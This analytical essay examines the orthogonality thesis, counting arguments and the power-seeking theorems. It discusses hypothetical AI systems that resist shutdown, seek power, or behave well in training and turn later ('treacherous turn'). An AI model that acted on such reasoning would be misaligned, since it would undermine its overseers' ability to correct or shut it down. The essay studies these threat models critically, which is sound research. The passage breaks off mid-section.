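Geraschenko (2016), in *I'm skeptical of Orthogonal*, worried that people read the thesis in a way that is "true-but-useless" when they defend it and "useful-but-implausible" when they draw conclusions from it. He tested it on several imaginary agents, including one with circular preferences (A over B, B over C and C over A) and one that wants as much as possible of phlogiston, a substance that chemists once wrongly believed existed. Supporters told him that circular preferences don't count as goals. He replied that a powerful agent's understanding of the world probably rules out other goals too. The thesis is a tautology if "goal" means whatever goal a powerful agent can have, and he thought it was probably false if "goal" means anything we can't yet exclude.

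He also objected to Yudkowsky's argument from the size of the space of possible minds, comparing it to the claim that some integer must have two different prime factorisations because "there are so many integers". There are infinitely many integers, but a theorem proves that none of them has two, so a large number of candidates doesn't guarantee even one example. This is an objection to a kind of counting, but Yudkowsky was using the size of the space to argue that at least one mind with a given goal exists, which is a much weaker conclusion than that an AI will probably have that goal.

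Yudkowsky conceded much of this. In his replies he called the size of mind space a strong intuition pump, but said it would prove too much if used to settle the argument, since it would also support circular preferences. He put more weight on other arguments, including two that don't count minds. In one, Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he doesn't want the murders that would follow. For the same sort of reason, a paperclip maximiser would refuse to become kind. The other uses mathematical formulas for idealised agents with enormous computing power that optimise any goal we write into them. Geraschenko answered that one can reject the view that all intelligent minds must want the same thing without accepting orthogonality, and that the arguments don't establish the thesis for the agents we ought to care about.

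The Effective Altruism Forum essay on "2.5" orthogonality theses distinguishes two stronger claims that people confuse with the possibility reading. The moderate one is that there is a substantial chance of unfriendly AI. The extreme one is that intelligence and motivation are almost unrelated, so an AI's goals will almost certainly be incompatible with human survival. The essay's author ran two small polls on how readers understood the thesis. In one, 14 of 16 people chose the answer that intelligence and goals have no relationship or only an extremely weak one. In the other, worded differently, 10 of 13 chose an answer about theoretical possibility. These polls don't establish much, particularly as some people may have taken "no relationship" to mean only that neither logically implies the other.

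The essay quotes Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, and his remark is better evidence that some people do hold the likelihood reading. Unless we have a specific reason to think we will be sampling from a tiny part of an enormous space, he asked, "why should we believe we will hit the target?" Miles treats making an AI as drawing from a space of goals, and he expects anyone who thinks the draw is uneven to explain why.

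In 2023 Belrose said that the orthogonality thesis was trivial, false or unintelligible. Roughly, it is trivial if it concerns only which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, and false if it concerns how probable they are. One reply was that an obvious claim is still worth making when people believe the opposite, as Yudkowsky himself once did. He had argued that we should build superintelligence because it would help with almost any ultimate goal, such as joy, truth or freedom. But it would help just as much with filling the world with paperclips, so the argument gives no reason to build it until we know which goal it will have. According to the reply, thinking about orthogonality helped change his mind.

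Others in that discussion thought this refuted only an extreme form of the hope that an AI will work out for itself what is good. One pointed out that the thesis could even encourage a developer to press ahead, since it allows a superintelligence to have good goals as readily as bad ones. Yudkowsky accepts this in his entry, where he uses the thesis to show both that people could build a nice AI and that, if they try and fail, the AI will not decide to be nice anyway.

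The charge of sliding from possible to likely was already old by 2024. The dispute about scheming added the rejection of the principle of indifference, which is a reply to people like Miles, who see that possibility isn't enough and appeal to the size of the space to fill the gap. In comments on LessWrong, Belrose called the problems with counting arguments in general "decisive", and said that one always needs "some kind of mechanistic story" to justify a uniform probability in a particular case. The overfitting parody is harder to carry over, because it depends on how neural networks learn, while the orthogonality thesis covers minds of every kind.

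### Belrose's reading of *Superintelligence*

*Deconstructing Bostrom's Classic Argument for AI Doom* (Belrose, 11 March 2024) presents a video discussion between Belrose and Lance Bush, a social psychologist and philosopher. They started with the orthogonality thesis and went on to Bostrom's wider argument for catastrophe. Belrose wrote that she was much prouder of this discussion than of her essay on counting arguments.

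In the comments, Belrose said that the orthogonality thesis is trivially true only under unhelpful definitions of "intelligence" and "goal". She considered it false, and trivial even if it were true. Her more serious charge was that chapters 7 and 8 of Bostrom's book, on the most straightforward reading, are "just a possibility-therefore-probability fallacy". She argued that Bostrom would otherwise have had little need to bring up a claim as weak as the orthogonality thesis.

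One commenter agreed that the thesis was obvious and replied that it was supposed to be. Bostrom had added a separate premise, that simple goals are technically easier to build, and the forecast came from there. The passage that the commenter quoted from Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, runs roughly as follows:

1. By the orthogonality thesis, we can't just assume that a superintelligence will share the values we associate with wisdom, such as benevolence or scientific curiosity.
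2. It may be possible, with deliberate effort, to build one that values human welfare.
3. It is "no less possible", and "technically a lot easier", to build one that values only calculating the digits of pi.
4. So without a special effort, the first superintelligence "may have some such random or reductionistic final goal".

The commenter seems right about how this passage works. The third step contains two claims, one about possibility and one about ease, and only the claim about ease supports a forecast. Bostrom also limits the conclusion to the case where nobody makes a special effort, which would be odd to add if he thought the number of goals settled the matter.

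But Belrose's reading has some basis in the text. Chapter 8 is called "Is the default outcome doom?", and in it Bostrom writes that the first superintelligence "could easily have non-anthropomorphic final goals". "Easily" could mean that nothing prevents it or that it is quite likely, and a reader could slip from the first meaning to the second. The word "random" also fits poorly with a premise about ease. If simple goals are easier to build, we should expect a simple goal, whereas most randomly picked goals would be complicated. At least one prominent reader, the philosopher William MacAskill, took away the stronger message. In describing the scenario most closely associated with the book, he wrote that the AI's aims would "almost certainly" differ from humanity's.

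Her argument that Bostrom would otherwise have had no use for the thesis is less convincing. He uses it in the first step to reject the assumption that intelligence brings good values, and a claim about possibility is enough for that. *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid*, a forum post about Müller and Cannon's paper, shows how limited a conclusion such a claim supports. It concludes from orthogonality and loss of control only that a superintelligence might have a goal at odds with human existence.

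The commenter also thought Bostrom was partly to blame for the misreading, since he could have named the fallacy and disclaimed it. More importantly, the commenter rejected the premise about ease and expected Bostrom's arguments for it to be weak. Belrose and the commenter therefore both doubted Bostrom's case for expecting alien goals, but Belrose thought the error was in the inference, while the commenter thought it was in a premise.

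### The strong form and the supply of training data

They also disagreed about the strong form of the thesis, that an agent pursuing a goal intelligently need be no more complicated or difficult than the goal itself. Yudkowsky explains it by supposing that aliens offer us a fortune for every paperclip we make. We would have no special trouble working out how to make a lot of them. An agent that simply wants paperclips faces the same practical questions, so the strong form implies that it can answer them at least as well as we would.

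The strong form allows for goals that are difficult or impossible in themselves, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd. It also leaves out goals that dictate how the agent must think, such as making paperclips for some ultimate reason other than valuing paperclips. A participant in another discussion suggested the goal of covering the universe in paperclips while believing that 4 is prime. That goal is short to state, but an agent with a false belief about arithmetic might have trouble with the engineering it requires.

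The strong form is a substantive claim that could turn out to be false. Yudkowsky wrote that he meant it as a claim about what is true in practice, and he gave conditions that would refute it. It would be false if a paperclip maximiser could keep its goal only through a defect that stopped it from noticing how pointless paperclips are and also made it less intelligent. It would also be false if agents had special difficulty in continuing to pursue any goal except being nice.

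The commenter considered the strong form fairly obvious too, but Belrose thought it was "pretty obviously false", because knowledge and skills are not neutral between goals. She argued that some goals are much harder to instil in an AI than others, since the relevant training data is harder to find. In her view, Yudkowsky was still thinking of AI as programs that people write by hand and had ignored the supply of data. She cited the economist Robin Hanson, who had argued years earlier that the key ingredient of intelligence is "content". On this view, the goal of helping people would be easier to instil than the goal of counting grains of sand, because developers can find a vast amount of writing in which people help each other and almost none in which someone devotes great intelligence to counting sand.

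The commenter agreed that some goals are harder to specify with the data available, but distinguished how competently an AI pursues a goal from whether it pursues the goal at all. Another participant doubted that data is always the limit, because AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned with only computing power, an algorithm and a simulation of the game. This seems to qualify Belrose's objection more than refute it, since self-play works where a computer can generate the experience and check the result, which is possible for chess but not for human welfare. The goals that are easiest to instil may therefore depend on the training method, and they need not be the safest.

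Whether the objection counts against the strong form depends on whether that form is about which agents can exist or which can be created. As last updated in February 2025, Yudkowsky's entry refers to the "existence" of an intelligent agent with a given goal. The original entry also says that the thesis covers the whole space of designs and need not hold for every method of building agents. On that wording, a shortage of data about sand doesn't matter. But one critic quoted a version that says "creating" instead of "existence", and the shortage would be the kind of extra difficulty that this version rules out. The objection also applies to anyone who uses the strong form to predict what developers will end up with.

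People sometimes add to the thesis the idea that an AI's goals and its intelligence are separate parts. *Orthogonality is expensive* describes the thesis as the claim that developers can cleanly separate the two. A reader replied that the usual thesis requires only that, for each goal, some possible AI pursues it. Even if nobody can make a dangerous system by joining the goal of a simple industrial controller to the intelligence of a friendly AI, someone might still produce a highly intelligent industrial controller another way. Belrose and Pope's criticism of the "goal slot" therefore counts against the idea of separate parts, but not against the usual thesis.

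The 2026 essay *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* grants that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is possible but denies that we should expect realistic training and competition to produce one. As the maximiser's understanding of physics changes, it has to keep working out what its old concept of a paperclip refers to. It also has to resist changes to its motives that would make it more adaptable. Rivals that value intelligence for its own sake don't have to do either, and the essay predicts that they will tend to win.

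This argument doesn't rely on counting or indifference, but it has other weaknesses, as the essay partly acknowledges. An agent with a crude goal might gain control of everything before competition eliminated it. A commenter added that ants do very well without much intelligence, and that many simple agents that copy themselves quickly might outcompete a few clever ones. The essay also doesn't claim that the winners would be good for people. Someone can therefore reject the idea that goals are drawn at random from all possible goals and still expect goals that humans would not want.

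### What the objections reach

On the possibility reading, the orthogonality thesis requires no counting or probability estimates, so rejecting the principle of indifference doesn't affect it. The overfitting parody doesn't defeat it either. The corresponding claim about networks is that a network can fit its training data and still fail on new data. Goldstein and colleagues' poisoned networks demonstrate that this is true, and Belrose and Pope never denied it.

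The possibility reading is safe from these objections, but it gives no forecast, because it is compatible with any probability of a badly motivated AI, from zero to one. It also doesn't imply that an AI will have a stable goal. Another commenter on Belrose's post noted that the space of possible minds also contains agents whose goals drift at random, agents whose goals people can change from outside, and minds with no goals at all.

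The strong form gives no forecast by itself, but we can make one by adding an assumption about simplicity. In *The Obliqueness Thesis*, Jessica Taylor takes the strong form to imply that the code for an agent is about as long as the code for its intelligence plus the code for its goal, plus a constant. If we also halve an agent's probability for every extra bit of code, as in Solomonoff induction, the more likely of two equally intelligent agents is the one whose goal takes less code. This probability comes entirely from the halving rule, which Belrose had already objected to when Hubinger used it, because SGD does not search through programs of different lengths.

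The objections apply in full to the likelihood reading, because it moves from a count of goals to a probability, and that step needs something like indifference to justify it. The reading also faces Bertrand's problem, since nobody has said which way of dividing up the space of goals is right. It is weaker in one respect than the strict counting argument for scheming, because Carlsmith's version covers only models that get high reward, whereas Miles's remark doesn't account for what training selects.

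Belrose and Pope's addition parody concerned only functions that already get the 992 training problems right. If we instead draw a function at random from all possible functions, the chance that it gets those problems right is 1 in 19,999^992, or about 1 in 10^4,267. By this reasoning, we would expect a trained network to fail on its own training examples. We could repair the argument by counting only goals that would lead to good performance in training, but it would then become an argument about scheming and would need the same defence.

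A forecast could also be based on what training selects. Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model* starts from the principle that we should expect an AI to have motivations that make it behave in ways that cause training to select those motivations. One hypothesis it considers is that a powerful AI ends up with an "almost arbitrary" long-term goal. An AI with such a goal could do very well in training, so a person can take arbitrary goals seriously without treating every goal as equally likely from the start.

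### Whether simple goals are easier to build

A count of goals would weigh against Bostrom's premise about ease. If each goal is a string of 1,000 bits, fewer than one in a thousand can have a description shorter than 990 bits, because there are fewer than 2^990 such descriptions. Nearly all of the goals are therefore about as complicated as goals of that length can be, and someone who picked at random would almost never get anything as simple as calculating pi. Rejecting the principle of indifference therefore does not refute the premise.

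Bostrom's reason for it comes from programming. In the book, he imagines a programmer who wants an AI to promote happiness and has to express this goal in code. Programming languages have no built-in term for happiness, so the programmer would have to define it using terms the language does have. The digits of pi, by contrast, have an exact mathematical definition.

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, objects that many supposedly simple goals are not simple. Before an AI can maximise paperclips, it needs to know whether staples count, whether a clip 20 nanometres long counts, and whether an object is still a paperclip if no paper is left for it to hold. Nobody could settle all such questions in advance, so the AI would have to learn what its goal is. He argues that it would do this by trying to make its goals and beliefs cohere, which would lead it to consider what its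 designers wanted and eventually what everyone else wants. He gives about a 30% chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical.

Petersen's questions make paperclips a poor example of a simple goal, but they are less of a problem for pi. He allows that an AI might have a simple goal it does not need to learn, such as maximising objects of one exact alloy, shape and size, and says that in this case "we would still be in serious trouble". The later steps of his argument are less secure than the first. He himself mentions the objection that a tyrant who seeks to maximise suffering could be thoroughly coherent.

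Belrose and Pope's simplicity parody, about a network that gives the same answer to all new data, is a more general threat to the premise. We can construct a similar case for handwritten programs. A calculator that always displays 7 is much easier to build than one that adds, but nobody concludes that the first calculators were likely to do that. People wanted calculators that add, and they made the effort to build them.

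Bostrom's phrase about a special effort is compatible with this answer, but the argument then depends on whether good goals require more effort than developers would make anyway. The "2.5" essay likewise argues that most developers will give an AI human-compatible goals if doing so is not vastly harder than giving it other goals, because that is what they want.

One difference between the cases helps Bostrom. A calculator that always displays 7 fails its first test, whereas a superintelligence that cared only about pi might behave well throughout its tests to have more time and resources for calculation later. In the book Bostrom calls the later change of behaviour a "treacherous turn". This difference protects the premise from the parody by assuming that the AI schemes. For a trained AI, the claim that simple goals are easier to build then becomes the simplicity argument for scheming, and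 depends on whether SGD favours simple goals in the relevant sense. Bostrom can also use Carlsmith's reply to the simplicity parody, because an AI that wants digits of pi before and after deployment has not switched goals. But the AI still has to do the extra reasoning that Carlsmith thought might count against schemers.

The comparison between happiness and pi also changes once developers train an AI on human writing. To predict what people write, a large language model has to learn a good deal about what they mean by "happiness", even though nobody has defined the term for it in code. Directing such a model towards happiness might take much less work than Bostrom's programmer feared. Belrose's point about data weakens the premise most here, because training data can describe at length a goal that is hard to define in code. But a model can know what people value without valuing it, and its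 training data will also contain a great deal about pi.

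## Carrying the objections to the power-seeking theorems

Six days before Belrose posted her discussion of *Superintelligence*, Turner published *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), an essay that quotes at length from a draft by Belrose and Pope. In a footnote he called himself "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments" and named two papers he had co-written. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proved that in certain environments the best policy for most goals is to keep options open. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extended the result to agents that do not choose perfectly. These theorems are among the most precise statements of the majority reading of instrumental convergence, yet Turner, who helped prove them, dismissed them in two sentences.

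Turner does not explain in the footnote why the papers are irrelevant. Elsewhere in the essay he regrets spending thousands of hours on the theorems, but he blames a different mistake, the belief that reinforcement learning (training by reward) produces systems that try to maximise reward. He argues that in the most useful modern methods, reward only controls how strongly each piece of experience changes the network's parameters, so a network can learn to act in ways that earn reward without having reward as a goal.

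Several commenters thought Turner had overstated this. One pointed to AlphaZero, which plans by searching through possible moves and, with enough search, would settle on whatever play earns the most reward. Turner replied that most of AlphaZero's strength comes from its learned judgement of positions, since it plays extremely well even without search. This dispute is about whether trained systems resemble the agents in the theorems, but the objection to counting would apply even if they did.

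Turner is writing only about text predictors lightly adjusted with human feedback, not about systems that developers deliberately train to be autonomous agents. He does worry about people using added software to turn AIs into agents and then giving them large projects. It is unclear how much limiting the argument this way leaves out. One commenter suspected that GPT-4 and Claude 3 had already been trained with quite a lot of reinforcement learning on tasks such as coding, and wondered whether that still counted as light.

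### How the theorems define power

The theorems of Turner and colleagues describe an agent in a Markov decision process, a simplified world with a finite number of states. At each step the agent takes an action, which moves it to another state, possibly with some randomness. A reward function represents the agent's goal by assigning a number to every state. The discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, determines how much the agent cares about the future. A reward t steps away counts for γ^t of its value, so if γ is 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35%. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects as much discounted reward as possible.

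Power, on their definition, is the ability to achieve a range of goals. To measure the power of a state, we work out how well an optimal agent could do from there under each goal, then average over the goals. For a probability distribution D over reward functions, the formula is

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average, over R drawn from D, of [V(s, γ) − R(s)],

where V(s, γ) is the most discounted reward that an agent with reward function R can collect starting from state s. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent had no control over starting there. The factor in front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

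Suppose an agent has two available actions. The first leads to outcome A, which we can think of as being shut down, and the agent stays there for good. The second leads to a junction where the agent can choose outcome B, C or D and then stays in that outcome. We draw a reward for each outcome independently, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. An agent in A gets A's reward, which averages 1/2, so the power of A is 1/2. An agent at the junction can choose the best of three outcomes, whose reward averages 3/4, so the second action leads to more power.

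This ranking depends on D. If D contains only one goal, which rewards only A, then A has as much power as any state can have. Turner and colleagues make the same point about a dead-end state in their own example. They therefore needed a way to say that the junction offers more power in general, without picking one distribution as the right one.

They also show that optimal policies are not power-seeking by definition. In one of their environments, an action leading to a state with power 3/4 is best for only a third of goals, while an alternative leading to a state with power 2/3 is best for the other two thirds. The more powerful state gives access to every outcome the other does, plus one more, but going there is a detour for most goals.

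### Relabelling goals

They solve this by comparing each goal with the versions of it produced by relabelling the outcomes, which together form its orbit. Suppose a goal gives 10 points to A, 5 to B, 2 to C and nothing to D. There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to assign those four numbers, each of which ranks the outcomes differently. A comes first in 6 of the 24 rankings, and the second action is better in the other 18.

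The proof matches each goal that ranks A first with three goals that favour the second action, made by swapping A's reward with that of B, C or D. Two different goals that rank A first never share a match, so at least three quarters of the orbit must favour the second action, whatever rewards we began with. Turner and Tadepalli use a smaller example from the game Pac-Man, in which the player can die immediately, reach a cherry or reach an apple. Dying is best in only two of the six versions of each goal.

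We can relabel whole probability distributions over goals in the same way. In the first paper, a statement holds for "most" distributions if, in every orbit, at least as many members strictly satisfy it as strictly violate it. This is a weak sense of "most", because an even split is enough. Turner and Tadepalli strengthened it by showing that, under some conditions, the members that strictly satisfy the statement outnumber those that strictly violate it by at least n to 1, where n is 3 in our example.

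The main result about shutdown concerns agents that maximise their average reward over the long run. If such an agent can reach several states and stay in any of them, most reward functions make it best to avoid ending up in any given one. Shutdown is one such state, and the agent cannot leave it, so these agents tend to avoid it. In Pac-Man, a player who walks into a ghost reaches one "game over" state but could reach thousands of other outcomes by going elsewhere. Most reward functions therefore favour survival, although most of them do not resemble the game's usual score. For agents that discount the future, the theorems require the possibilities opened by one action to contain a relabelled copy of those opened by the other. Turner and colleagues describe this condition as hard to satisfy.

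The first paper assumes a finite world and an agent that can observe all of it and act optimally, and it says that the results do not prove that superintelligent AIs will seek power. (The philosopher David Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, raises five challenges to theorems of this kind.)

The second paper drops the assumption of optimality. It considers any procedure that turns a setting, such as the reward function that developers supply, into an outcome. The procedure is retargetable away from A if, whenever a setting leads it to A, relabelling the setting leads it elsewhere. An agent that chooses A regardless of the setting is not retargetable. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate the idea with Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game that is difficult because rewards are rare. The learning algorithm DQN cannot find its way out of the first room, so changing the rewards for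 items elsewhere cannot make it leave. Another algorithm, Go-Explore, is much better at exploring, so developers can redirect it more easily.

From this, Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will generally be more retargetable, and that with advanced reinforcement learning most settings of the reward function would therefore produce agents that tend to seek power. This claim involves counting the reward functions that people might choose, whereas the counting argument for scheming involves counting the models that SGD might find. "Most" also refers to different agents trained on different goals, which was a point at issue in an exchange with Jannes Elstner, who had written an account of the theorems. But developers will train a particular agent on a reward function they have chosen for a reason.

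### From the theorem to a forecast

Suppose that developers have mostly succeeded in producing AIs that accept shutdown, so that training puts 90% of its probability on goals that rank A first. The second action then has only a 10% chance of being best, even though 18 of the 24 rankings favour it.

The theorem is still true. Suppose training spreads the other 10% evenly over goals that put B, C or D first, and treats goals with the same favourite alike. Relabelling then gives four distributions, each with 90% of its probability on a different favourite. In the original, the second action is best 10% of the time. In each of the other three, A comes first with probability 1/30, so the second action is best about 97% of the time. Three of the four distributions therefore favour the second action, as the theorem requires, but the original, which describes our training process, favours the first.

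The theorem itself does not need the principle of indifference, because it is about how many members of an orbit have a certain property, and that count is the same whether or not the members are equally likely. But to forecast that a particular AI will prefer the second action, we have to assume that the distribution training produces is a typical member of its orbit. If we have no other evidence about training, indifference is the obvious way to justify that assumption.

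The theorem covers every distribution, not only an even one, but it still has this problem, because treating distributions as equally likely is no safer here than treating goals as equally likely. If we treat our four distributions as equally likely, the chance that the second action is best is (10% + 3 × 96⅔%)/4 = 75%, the same answer we would have got by treating the 24 rankings as equally likely to begin with.

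Turner and colleagues had noticed this gap. They say in a footnote that "most" gives every member of an orbit equal weight, although people may be more likely to specify some members than others. In their discussion, they write that "in the absence of prior information" we should expect an arbitrary reward function to encourage power-seeking under the conditions of the theorems, but that we do have prior information, because designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They thought it might still be hard to find one that does not encourage the bad kind of power-seeking. Turner later described the papers as irrelevant counting arguments, which therefore seems fair as a criticism of using them for forecasts but does not identify a mistake in the mathematics.

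The theorems also face a version of Bertrand's problem, because we have to decide what to relabel. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player can start by moving left, right, up or down, or by jumping. Turner and Tadepalli suppose that the player will die unless it goes down. If goals attach rewards to the first action, at least four fifths of each orbit favours an action that kills the player. If goals attach rewards to where the player ends up, most of them favour going down and surviving. Both results are correct, but they imply opposite answers about what a randomly chosen agent would do.

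Turner and Tadepalli prefer outcomes because a method for redirecting an agent's individual actions is less useful in practice than one for redirecting what it achieves. This is a better reason than indifference because it comes from what people want AI systems for. But it only helps decide which kind of goal to consider, and doesn't show that training will pick evenly among goals of that kind.

### How much selection cancels a majority

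Even a very large majority may not be worth much if training is selective. Suppose that 99% of goals favour power and 1% are exceptions, and that training is 100 times as likely to produce any given exception as any given goal of the other kind. The odds in favour of an exception are then 1 × 100 to 99 × 1, or 100 to 99, which is a chance of just over 50%. In general, if exceptions make up a share e of all goals and training favours each of them by a factor of k, the chance of getting an exception is

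ek / (ek + 1 − e).

In our example with four outcomes, exceptions make up a quarter of the rankings, and favouring each of them by a factor of 27 raises their combined chance from 25% to 90%. If only one goal in a million is an exception, training has to favour it about a million to one to make the odds even, which is about twenty of the halvings in Carlsmith's example. Training could also favour the power-seeking goals. If it favours each of them 100 to 1, exceptions that make up 1% of goals have a combined chance of about one in 10,000.

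So we can infer little from the size of a majority until we know what training selects for. If an AI openly resists shutdown during training, developers can give that behaviour a low reward, and k could be enormous. If the AI wants power but behaves well for now, k depends entirely on the inductive bias of SGD. A forecast based on the power-seeking theorems then faces the same uncertainty as Carlsmith's argument about scheming.

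### Goals that fit the training data

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, tried to take training into account. They agreed that we cannot immediately infer from the earlier theorems what a trained agent will do, because training shapes an agent's goals to reflect our preferences. They therefore considered only the "training-compatible" goals, the reward functions for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. They assumed that the agent learns one of these goals, picked uniformly at random.

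Their agent finds itself in a new situation where one action shuts it down. The others lead to various states, and n of these are places that the agent can return to often enough to collect more discounted reward than a single visit would give. The argument runs as follows:

1. Take a training-compatible goal for which shutdown is the best choice. Since the agent collects the reward for shutdown only once, and could collect the reward at any of the n places repeatedly, shutdown must have a higher reward than any of them.
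2. Swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for one of the n places. The agent now does better by avoiding shutdown and going to that place.
3. The swap changes only the rewards of states that the agent never met in training, so the new goal fits the training data just as well.
4. There are n such swaps, and they all give different goals. So for each compatible goal that accepts shutdown, there are at least n that avoid it.

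At least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals therefore lead the agent to avoid shutdown. This minimum is 75% with three suitable places and 99% with 99.

This improves on counting all goals because it answers the complaint that the earlier theorems ignored training. But Krakovna and Kramar explicitly make the assumption that Belrose and Pope reject. In this model, a compatible goal can assign any rewards to new states, much as a function in the overfitting parody can give any answers to new addition problems. SGD does not choose evenly among those functions, so we need some reason to think it chooses evenly among these goals.

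Krakovna and Kramar's own example suggests that training doesn't select evenly among the goals that fit it. In the game CoinRun, researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far end. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end of the level. Krakovna and Kramar rightly present this as a case where an agent learned an unintended goal that fitted its training. But if the agent had drawn its rewards for the new levels at random, we would have no reason to expect it to keep heading for the end. It behaved as though one simple feature of the training levels still mattered. The example still supports the worry that developers may not get the goal they intended.

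Krakovna and Kramar make two other assumptions that matter a great deal. The first is that the agent cannot get back from the new situation to any state it met in training, so training has no influence on what the states it can reach are worth. The second is that no reward is negative. If every state gave the agent a reward of -1, shutdown would give it -1 once and staying on would give it -1 at every step, so it would do better to accept shutdown. They state both assumptions openly, along with the assumption that the agent learns a goal at all, and say they would like future work to relax some of them.

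### Arguing from a goal to its means

Some people defend instrumental convergence by denying that it was ever a counting argument. A commenter on *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, who was puzzled to see Turner put the power-seeking papers in that category, thought that power-seeking came from optimisation pressure on a system and did not depend on counting. We can develop this into a fuller defence using the goal-by-goal reading:

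1. Suppose an AI has some goal G and is able to plan.
2. In its situation, staying in operation or gaining resources would help it achieve G by more than the attempt would cost.
3. So the AI has reason to do these things.

This argument doesn't depend on how the AI came to have G. Omohundro's chess robot would have the same reason to avoid being switched off whether a programmer wrote its goal or SGD produced it. If SGD almost never produced such a goal, the argument would still be sound, but it would seldom apply. The argument never infers a probability from a number of possibilities, so neither the overfitting parody nor the rejection of indifference affects it.

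Belrose and Pope's goal reductionism is a more serious objection because it challenges the first premise. If an AI has only a collection of habits that different situations activate, we may not be able to predict its behavior from a goal we attribute to it. But this objection would apply just as well if there were only one possible goal, so it is separate from the objection to counting.

The defence succeeds, but it gives no forecast without a probability that the AI will have a goal like G, and people who use the goal-by-goal argument sometimes return to counting goals at this point. Another commenter, who put the chance that alignment is hard between 10% and 99%, told Turner that removing the counting argument changed almost nothing for them, because they relied on the intuition that scheming is "instrumental for a large class of goals". The intuition starts with what follows from each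 goal, but "a large class" still refers to the number of goals. If that number is supposed to make scheming more likely, we have to ask why training would produce a goal from that class.

Some answers to this don't rely on counting. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) first argues that highly capable AIs will probably develop misaligned goals with a broad scope, then discusses what such goals would lead them to do. It also argues that training would reinforce goals that motivate power-seeking, because an AI that expects its supervisors to punish bad behaviour will behave well and earn high reward. This claim about training seems to explain why training might fail to remove such a goal once it exists. It does less to explain why the goal would appear, or why training would favour it over an honest goal that earns the same reward.

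We could also argue that developers will aim for such goals. Someone who wants an AI to complete a long project has to train it to keep working towards a distant result, and staying in operation is useful for that kind of goal. Turner accepts much of this. A commenter asked him about training powerful AIs for a very long time on varied tasks, with rewards for outcomes, until they learned to pursue goals in many circumstances. He agreed that this could be a very bad idea. "You train for agency, you might well get agency," he wrote, and he thought this agency might be broad in scope, but it was still not obvious to him that such training would lead to catastrophe by default.

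### Limited, short-term and deferential goals

The goal-by-goal argument depends on the details of each goal, so its conclusion varies from goal to goal. It is most convincing for goals with no natural end, such as playing as much good chess as possible, because every additional hour of operation helps.

A limited goal gives an agent weaker reasons to seek power. Turner and Tadepalli mention an agent that gets a reward only for remaining where it started. Any reasonable training method would teach it to stay put, and it would have no use for keys or swords, although it would still have a reason to prevent anyone from moving it. An AI whose goal is to deliver one parcel needs to stay in operation until the parcel is delivered. After that, it can gain only more certainty, like Bostrom's agent that keeps recounting its 32 paperclips. If the AI is already 99.9% sure that it has succeeded, staying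 on can raise its chance of success by at most 0.1 percentage points. It should therefore let people switch it off if resisting has a 1% chance of making someone take the parcel back. But if resisting has no downside, even a tiny gain is enough, so long as the AI cares about nothing else. Bostrom's example therefore depends on the agent having no better use for its resources and losing nothing by using them.

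With short-term goals, the incentive can disappear. Turner and colleagues note that when γ is 0 the agent cares only about the next state, so the number of options beyond it makes no difference. If rewards for different states are independent and have the same distribution, an action that leads to many later options is then no more likely to be best than one that leads to few. Krakovna and Kramar's condition shows how quickly this changes as γ rises. A place that is d steps away, where the agent can stay once it arrives, counts towards n only if γ^(d − 1)/(1 − γ) is greater than 1. When γ is 0.5, only places one step away qualify. When γ is 0.9, the limit is 22 steps, and when γ is 0.99 it is 459. An AI that cares about nothing after its current task has little reason to acquire resources that would only be useful later, which is also why Carlsmith's schemer has to care about what happens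 after the episode. But a short-term goal doesn't rule out every kind of power-seeking. An AI that wants to finish a task in the next hour still has reason to stop someone from switching it off in the next ten minutes.

Deferential goals can reverse the conclusion. If an AI wants to do what its operators ask, including shutting down, then resisting a shutdown request would directly frustrate its goal. In the example with four outcomes, a shutdown request makes this AI rank A first, so it is one of the exceptions the theorem allows.

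The exact content of the goal matters, though. An AI that wants to satisfy as many of its operators' requests as possible over the next ten years has a reason to stay in operation, because it can't satisfy requests once it is off. It may also have a reason to discourage the operators from asking it to shut down. An AI that simply obeys whatever they ask at the moment, and doesn't care which requests they make, has neither reason. The two would behave identically in training if shutdown never came up and they had no opportunity to influence the operators. Developers might describe both as obedient. They can use the goal-by-goal argument to work out which one to worry about, but not which one SGD is more likely to produce.

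Even if an agent's goal clearly favours power, the argument may not predict much about what the agent will do. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds some truth in the claim that power is a convergent goal, but points out that in many situations we can't rank an agent's options by how much power they offer. If one option brings more money and another brings more allies, for example, we can't predict which the agent will take just from knowing that it wants power. The paper argues that convergence is more likely to predict behaviour when agents have an opportunity to gain absolute or nearly absolute power. That much power would help an agent pursue almost any goal, so we would need to know less about its goal to predict what it would do. We would still need to know that the goal was not an exception, such as a deferential goal that forbids taking such power.

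## Objections to instrumental convergence that grant random goals

A forecast of catastrophe based on the majority reading of instrumental convergence relies on four claims:

1. An AI's final goal is, in effect, a random draw from the possible goals.
2. For most of those goals, getting more resources, better technology and so on would help.
3. An agent will usually pursue what would help it.
4. It will pursue enough power to disempower humanity permanently.

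People who reject the principle of indifference dispute the claim that goals are drawn at random. Three philosophers have questioned the rest of the argument, and most of their objections would matter even if goals were random.

### How Gallow samples desires

Gallow grants the random draw and asks what it lets us predict. He represents an agent's desires by a function D, which gives a number to each complete way the world could go (a "world"). The better a world satisfies the agent's desires, the higher its number. If P(W | A) is how likely the agent thinks world W is if it performs act A, its expected utility for A is

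EU(A) = the sum, over all worlds W, of P(W | A) × D(W),

and it chooses the act with the highest total. We know the agent's situation but not D, so we have to spread our own probabilities over the possible versions of D. Gallow counts desires as randomly sampled if they meet three conditions:

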